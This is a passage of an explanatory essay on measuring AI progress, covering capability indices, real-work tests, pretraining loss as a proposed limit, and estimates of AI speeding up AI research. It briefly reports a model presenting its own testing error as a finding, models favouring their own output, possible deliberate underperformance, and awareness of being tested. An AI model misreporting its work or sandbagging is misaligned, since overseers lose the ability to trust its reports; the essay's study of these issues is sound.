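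Lewis gives a more specific account of the time horizons. METR's set of tasks combines three benchmarks. The easiest quarter consists mainly of single steps in software work that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer programming tasks. The share of tasks that models solve began to rise faster when it passed about 25 per cent, which is where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

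Long tasks might separate models more sharply because one mistake can spoil the whole task. If a task has ten steps and all must be right, a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps completes 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of such tasks, and one that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps completes 60 per cent. A gain of 5 points on single steps becomes a gain of 25 points on the whole task. A model that improved at a steady rate on single steps would therefore appear to improve faster as the tests moved from short tasks to long ones.

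METR's equation uses one slope for all the tasks a model attempts, so a model's time horizon can fall when it does better on short tasks. Lewis reports that if we change the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, from 719 to around 540 minutes. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

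Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in three narrower sets of data and found one in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in a time-horizon measure, but not in WeirdML. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so it avoids the join between old and new tests that Lewis blames. The mathematics group does contain such a join, since only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that benchmark's slope is 30 to 40 per cent lower than the others'. Lewis thinks the acceleration there may also be smaller than in the full index, which would fit the explanation, but admits that this may be wishful reading and calls the whole case far from conclusive.

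The lack of an acceleration on one benchmark, WeirdML, doesn't settle the matter either, because reasoning models may have brought smaller gains on its problems. Ideally, models from before and after 2024 would take the same tests. But most of the earlier models would fail nearly all the new questions, and the later ones would pass nearly all the old ones, which is why Epoch AI needed to join tests.

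The agreement between the ECI and the time horizons is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it first appears. It is still good evidence that models from late 2024 onwards were much better at reasoning through long problems. An acceleration in that skill could matter more for an intelligence explosion than an acceleration in general capability, if the skill helps to build the next machine.

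### Growing children and rising IQ scores

Education researchers have a similar problem when they measure how much children learn from year to year. A reading test for seven-year-olds is too easy for fourteen-year-olds, so researchers link tests for neighbouring ages through shared questions or pupils, a method called vertical scaling. Lewis considers it the closest human counterpart of the ECI, and says the results depend heavily on how the scaling is done. Children seem to learn faster as they get older under one method and more slowly under another, and little in the data shows which is right.

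Those researchers also have far more data. A test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried by thousands of people. The ECI covers around 200 models and 41 benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. But a model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember earlier tests unless its makers train it on the questions, so in principle evaluators could collect much better data on models than anyone has on children.

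Another difficulty is that resetting a test's scale can hide a change in performance. Performance on IQ tests rose by the equivalent of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a pattern called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers reset the scale for each new edition to keep the average at 100, so the rise appears only when people take an old edition or researchers compare answers to the same questions across decades.

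The rise in scores is hard to take at face value. Three points a decade over sixty years adds up to 18 points, so the average person of 1930 would score 82 by the standards of 1990. With the usual spread of scores, about a fifth of the population of 1930 would fall below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, and hardly anyone believes that so many people were disabled. Scores also rose much more on abstract pattern puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, perhaps because schooling and modern work gave people more practice at abstract thinking.

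In 2004 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined whether the tests had measured the same trait in each cohort. If they had, two people with the same underlying ability should have the same expected score on every part of the test, regardless of cohort. This condition failed in the five datasets they studied. Some of the change in scores was specific to particular parts of the tests, so the change in total scores could not be read simply as a rise in general intelligence.

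The ECI equation makes the same assumption about generations of AI. Two models with equal capability should have the same expected score on each benchmark, even if one came out in 2023 and the other in 2026. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software show that models from the same year don't fit this pattern. If newer models also deviate from it in a consistent direction, for example because developers have concentrated on programming, part of the rise in the ECI will reflect that choice.

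Lewis finds some hope in the history of measuring temperature. Early thermometers used different liquids, each of which worked only over a limited range, and their readings did not quite agree. Scientists eventually developed a common scale by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. But they had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. The ECI's fixed points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose capabilities we know only from the tests.

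### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI has also tried to test models on real work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

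Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with 65 per cent each. They don't conclude that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the work, since the items a model misses may be the hardest. In one task, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the attempts produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

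Epoch AI repeated the test in November with the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models reached the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

| Model | ECI, November 2026 | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
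| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

OpenAI's model gained around five ECI points between the two rounds but did no better on the work tasks. In the first round, Fable 5.1 equalled GPT-6 Astra on the work tasks, although the ECI implies a 99 per cent chance that Astra is more capable.

The 17-point gap deserves some caution because it comes from only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation with its own taste in charts and articles. The gap also doesn't convert to a fixed number of ECI points. If the work tasks followed the ECI equation, it would equal about 11 ECI points with WeirdML's slope, but only about 4 with ARC-AGI's. Even so, a buyer who chose between the two models by their ECI scores would have missed a difference that Epoch AI's graders could see.

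Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, and choose tasks that are easy to mark. Developers may also train for the test. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In the November round, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would be a problem if a machine had to judge whether its successor was an improvement. A low score can also understate a model's ability if the model has poor tools or instructions, or deliberately holds back.

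The Remote Labor Index also tests real work, but across a wider range of jobs. It uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The best system managed 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared. These scores leave plenty of room for later generations to improve. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the models don't account for all of the rise.

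Tests of real work can become saturated too. Epoch AI has already dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If a model had a plain average of 65 per cent over 11 tasks, putting back a twelfth task that it completed perfectly would raise its average to 68. Removing tasks that models have mastered therefore lowers the average, even though no model has become worse.

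## When prediction loss and test scores rank models differently

A measure based on prediction needs no list of tasks, so nobody has to replace the tasks once models master them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that this measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan's figures include two models that prediction and test scores rank in opposite orders.

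### How to calculate pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error at the end of this stage. In the second stage, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

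In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate prediction loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss would be 1.03. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, would be 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

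A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can assign short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

Measuring prediction loss doesn't require anyone to write questions or mark answers, because the text already contains the correct next token. Predicting a worked physics solution takes some physics, and predicting a program takes some programming. But someone still has to choose the text, and that choice determines how much each ability affects the loss. For example, knowing history does little to lower a model's loss on computer code.

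### Pachocki's argument for a common limit

Pachocki argues that most methods in AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. On this view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves. This has some support from an earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which found that models of different sizes performed alike on tasks if they had the same pretraining loss.

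Loss also has practical advantages. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, lists several that Pachocki gave. Loss sums up many abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before the possibly riskier RL stage begins.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. These losses mean that the geometric mean probability the models gave to the correct next token was 40, 47 and 48 per cent respectively. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss fell by about 0.022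 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. At the recent rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.7 in about two and a half months. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of checking the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

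*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four problems with loss that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare across laboratories, it is far removed from evaluations that people can act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.7 whether a model can break into a computer network. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

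Loss can't reach zero, because some text, such as a random password, is unpredictable even for a perfect reader. The lowest possible loss, or floor, is unknown, which makes it hard to say how large an improvement is. For OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.904 to 0.732 would have removed 57 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 28 per cent if it were 0.3.

### Kaplan's counterexamples

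Kaplan focuses on advances outside pretraining. He compares scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with OpenAI's published losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

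One side of the dispute produced these scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. But that difference in configuration can't explain the differences among OpenAI's own models, and Epoch AI independently gives o1 and o3 public scores of 142.7 and 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures.

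Prediction loss and test scores rank models more consistently when the models are more alike. 机器之心 gives the loss and test score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss also has the higher score. The exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). The best internal model in November had both the lowest loss, 0.225, and the highest score, 186.3.

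Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound". A model that predicts well should reach at least a certain standard, and later training may take it much further.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A pretrained model imitates text, including the mistakes in it. Suppose it solves a certain kind of equation in 5 per cent of its attempts. RL rewards the successful attempts, so the methods behind them become more common, and the success rate might rise to 60 per cent. The pretraining loss stays the same because developers measured it before RL. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it.

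Averaging loss over tokens can also hide a large change in ability. For example, whether a 200-token solution is correct might depend on one token. If the model's probability for that token rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss per token falls by only (ln 9)/200, or about 0.011.

The scores of o1 and o3 reflect both reinforcement learning and the much larger amount of computing power these models use per answer to write out long chains of reasoning.

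Loss therefore describes a model at the end of pretraining, while test scores describe the finished system. GPT-4.5's base model predicted OpenAI's code better than o3's did, but o3 became better at the tasks in the index. The two rankings conflict only if someone treats either of them as a ranking of general intelligence.

The two measures also give different histories of progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Test scores rose quickly for much of that time. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with only 6 for non-reasoning models. Loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found the ECI's rise did not speed up as much.

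nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The writer suspects that both changes had the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Many people have instead attributed the second change to AI systems helping to build AI. The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

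The seven-fold acceleration in loss is no better a measure of how fast intelligence is growing. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it, so a person whose reactions become 10 per cent faster has not become 10 per cent more intelligent.

### Why laboratories can't compare their numbers directly

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text and in different units, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0.904. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of their curves.

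One difference is how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 1,200 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second would be beyond Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would be unfair to Anthropic. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

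Using the same sample of text for every model would remove another difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce one without much trouble. The text would have to be new to all the models, since a model predicts text from its own training data unusually well.

Even one company's curve may have flaws. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how text was split into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Recent models also train on more code, which could make them look better on a sample of only code.

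### How much progress would a limit on loss allow?

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. The study used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Ivanov measured each model's loss on text published after its training data ended, adjusted the loss for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date.

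At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code.

Ivanov concludes that if the pattern also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He stresses that the pattern may not hold for them, especially after a limit gives companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods. The limit would then slow progress by less than estimated. But if further gains from RL depend on better pretraining, the limit could slow progress by more than half.

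The 52 per cent estimate also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones, because it covers a period when all 19 models already used reasoning. OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3 took less than a year and added 22 points on Anthropic's index with almost no change in loss. If another new method had as large an effect, 52 per cent would be far too low.

### The better model and the more useful number

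A customer who wants help with programming should choose o3 over GPT-4.5 if o3 does the work better, regardless of which has the lower prediction loss. The singularity argument should also compare machines by how well they do the work, because a finished system would design the next machine. Loss is a good measure for a company deciding which pretrained model to develop further. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

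A limit needs a number that people can check and that companies can't easily manipulate. The number doesn't have to rank every model correctly. A fairground can set a minimum height for a ride because staff can check height in seconds, even though what matters is whether the safety bar holds the child.

Kaplan doubts that loss passes this test. A company could make its loss look worse by changing the end of pretraining or the format of the test text, without weakening the finished model. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't choose a model for its low loss. Making benchmark results look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect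 auditors to notice anything so crude, though subtler cases might be hard to define as cheating.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more RL, which can teach bad behaviour if the reward is badly designed. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

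Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, accept most of these criticisms and still support a limit. They argue that loss misses some gains, so the limit is incomplete, which is a reason to add other limits. Companies could correct the rule as they found ways around it. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They would therefore prefer to restrict developing such methods too, but think even a temporary delay would probably be worthwhile.

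This is a reasonable answer to the GPT-4.5 example, which shows that a limit on loss alone can stop the less capable of two models. That mistake matters less if a second limit, on the capability of finished systems, would stop the more capable one. Kaplan's own proposal similarly keeps loss as an early warning and adds a general capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the work of developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

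A regulatory threshold can also become less useful as methods change. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for their rules on the most advanced models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, needed fewer.

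## Measuring improvement by research speed and economic effects

Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss included measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Measures like this avoid the question of whether one machine is more intelligent than another. A machine counts as better if it speeds up research on its successors. Speed already has a ratio scale, since a team that does a year's work in six months has doubled its speed. Research speed is also close to the kind of self-amplifying capacity Chalmers's argument requires, because it concerns the ability to build better machines.

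### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research

Eth and Davidson built a simple model of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson measure progress by software efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. For example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software overall doubles about every six months.

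To measure efficiency, we only need to know when two systems perform equally well, not how far one is ahead of another. But when a method makes something possible for the first time, there is no older system that performs equally well to compare it with. ChatGPT was a modified version of GPT-3.5 that could hold a useful conversation, and Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to express that step as a number. They think new abilities like this have mattered more than efficiency gains.

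The central quantity, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far. If efficiency quadruples by the time the total reaches 2,000, it has doubled twice, so *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency grows with how fast research grows. For computer algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems typically rose by 28 per cent a year, while the number of people in computing grew by about 7 per cent. That suggests an *r* of around 4, though they warn against relying on it much. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

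We can now work out whether progress speeds up:

1. Let *S* be efficiency and *I* the total research so far. In suitable units, *S* = *I*^*r*, so *I* = *S*^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies *I* by 2^(1/*r*). The amount of new research that a doubling takes therefore also grows by this factor each time.
3. If AI researchers need half as much computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many. Assume that research speed is proportional to efficiency, so it doubles too.
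4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 years 4 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times add up to about four and a half years, so in theory efficiency passes every finite level by then. When *r* is 0.8, efficiency still grows without limit, but ever more slowly. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware includes both cases. They also expect *r* to fall eventually, since what a fixed amount of hardware can do must have some limit. An explosion would end when *r* dropped below 1.

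### What happens to *r* on another scale

Chalmers's strict tracking can fail when we rescale a capacity. The condition *r* > 1 is less sensitive to rescaling, as long as we account for how research speed depends on the new scale.

Suppose we replace efficiency *S* with *E* = *S*^*k*, where *k* is any positive number. Each doubling of total research now brings *kr* doublings of *E* instead of *r* doublings of *S*. But research speed, which was proportional to *S*, is proportional to *E*^(1/*k*). Each doubling of *E* therefore takes

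2^(1/(*kr*) − 1/*k*) = 2^((1/*r* − 1)/*k*)

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 exactly when the original *r* is greater than 1, whatever the value of *k*.

Software efficiency has two measures, which are related by a power. Training efficiency concerns the computing power needed to make a model, and runtime efficiency concerns the computing power needed to use one. Eth and Davidson consider an improvement that makes a model *Z* times smaller without loss of performance. Running the model then takes 1/*Z* as much computation. Training it takes 1/*Z*² as much, because each piece of data takes 1/*Z* as much computation and the smaller model needs only 1/*Z* as much data.

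If every improvement were of this type, an *r* of 0.8 for runtime efficiency would be an *r* of 1.6 for training efficiency. Someone who saw only the second figure might predict an explosion. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on runtime efficiency, which would rise only as the square root of training efficiency. Each doubling of training efficiency would take 2^(1/1.6 − 1/2) = 1.09 times as long as the last, so progress would still slow down. (Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to grow at similar rates in practice, because some other improvements make models cheaper to run but not to train.)

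The assumption that research speed is proportional to efficiency needs its own evidence. If doubling the number of AI researchers made research only √2 times as fast, *r* would have to be greater than 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, which would make up for some of the loss.

### Research can get harder while progress stays fast

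Thorstad argued against the proportionality thesis by citing the falling number of new drugs per dollar of research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found similar declines across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces. For the economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

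The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. By the end, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18.

Yet *r* for chips was high. In 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so output doubled about five times for each doubling of research. This calculation uses annual research instead of the cumulative total, but the two grow equally fast when research grows at a steady rate. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the type of chip used in AI.

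Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of only about a third for the whole economy. Chips had a much higher *r*, yet their research productivity fell faster, by nearly 7 per cent a year compared with about 5 per cent for the economy. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't refute the proportionality thesis. The thesis depends on whether output doubles more or less often than research does, and Thorstad's drug figures don't settle that for AI.

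### Gains that depend on the size of the computer

Many researchers combine hardware and software progress in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computation used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations and its algorithms are five times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁶. This measure works only if an improved algorithm brings the same proportional gain at every scale.

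Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the size of an efficiency gain often depends on the scale at which it is measured. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency for language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small models and added published estimates for others, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more at larger scales, especially the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use.

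Measured efficiency gains depend on the developer's scale and on the older method used as a baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers who kept moving to the largest available computers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less, at a rate much closer to that of hardware progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing the usual model of capability, *A* × *T*, with a deliberately extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Under the alternative, better algorithms help only a developer with enough computing power to use them. The table shows the effect of raising *A* from 100 to 1,000.

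| Training compute, *T* | Capability with *A* = 100 | Capability with *A* = 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The same discovery gives a tenfold gain to the developer with the most computing power and no gain to the other two. If hardware stopped growing at *T* = 100, AI researchers could keep improving *A* without making any model more capable.

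This is a serious problem for any estimate of *r* from the past, when computing power was growing fast. Eth and Davidson foresaw it and suggested that researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware. They also thought that researchers could save computing power by testing ideas on small models and predicting the results for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 this way, from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But tests on small models may not reveal an innovation that works only at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power could make such innovations harder to discover as well as to use.

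*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation, that developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones. If hardware had stopped improving, they might have looked for methods that worked on the computers they had. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the historical record, because hardware kept improving throughout it.

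### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates of *r* predict what might happen after AI takes over the research. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how much AI was already helping. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the broadest evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

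METR's main published measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the points per year that Anthropic's models had gained since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The data also included unreleased models, which make this reading much harder to defend.

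The figure also depends on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last result may differ because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. All these figures come from comparing slopes on a scale whose intervals Lewis disputes.

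METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further in the next year. But most of the tasks behind the index have clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to less well-defined work.

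Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy already contained a definition of this kind. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the report shows that Anthropic has crossed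 the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

The doubled rate is consistent with *r* being above or below 1, because research speeds up in either case when AI takes over work from people. The two cases differ later, in whether each further gain comes sooner than the last.

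### How much faster the researchers must be working

If the rate of progress has doubled, researchers must have become more than twice as fast. Cotra uses effective compute to estimate the size of their speedup.

Suppose that in a normal year, better software and more computing power each add 5 units to the logarithm of effective compute, for a total of 10. To double the total to 20 without faster growth in computing power, software has to add 15 units, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

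Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of their product. With fixed computing power, tripling output takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.

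A tenfold research speed-up means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people working in parallel usually achieve less than one person with ten times as long. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If experiments mattered less than Cotra supposes, a much smaller speed-up would produce the same progress. Self-reports are also weak evidence. When Anthropic's staff had earlier reported that Claude Mythos made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that AI had sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55. The essay expressed low confidence in the exact number, but predicted that well-informed employees would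 also put it closer to 1.5 than 4.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three quantities for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

For the first, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

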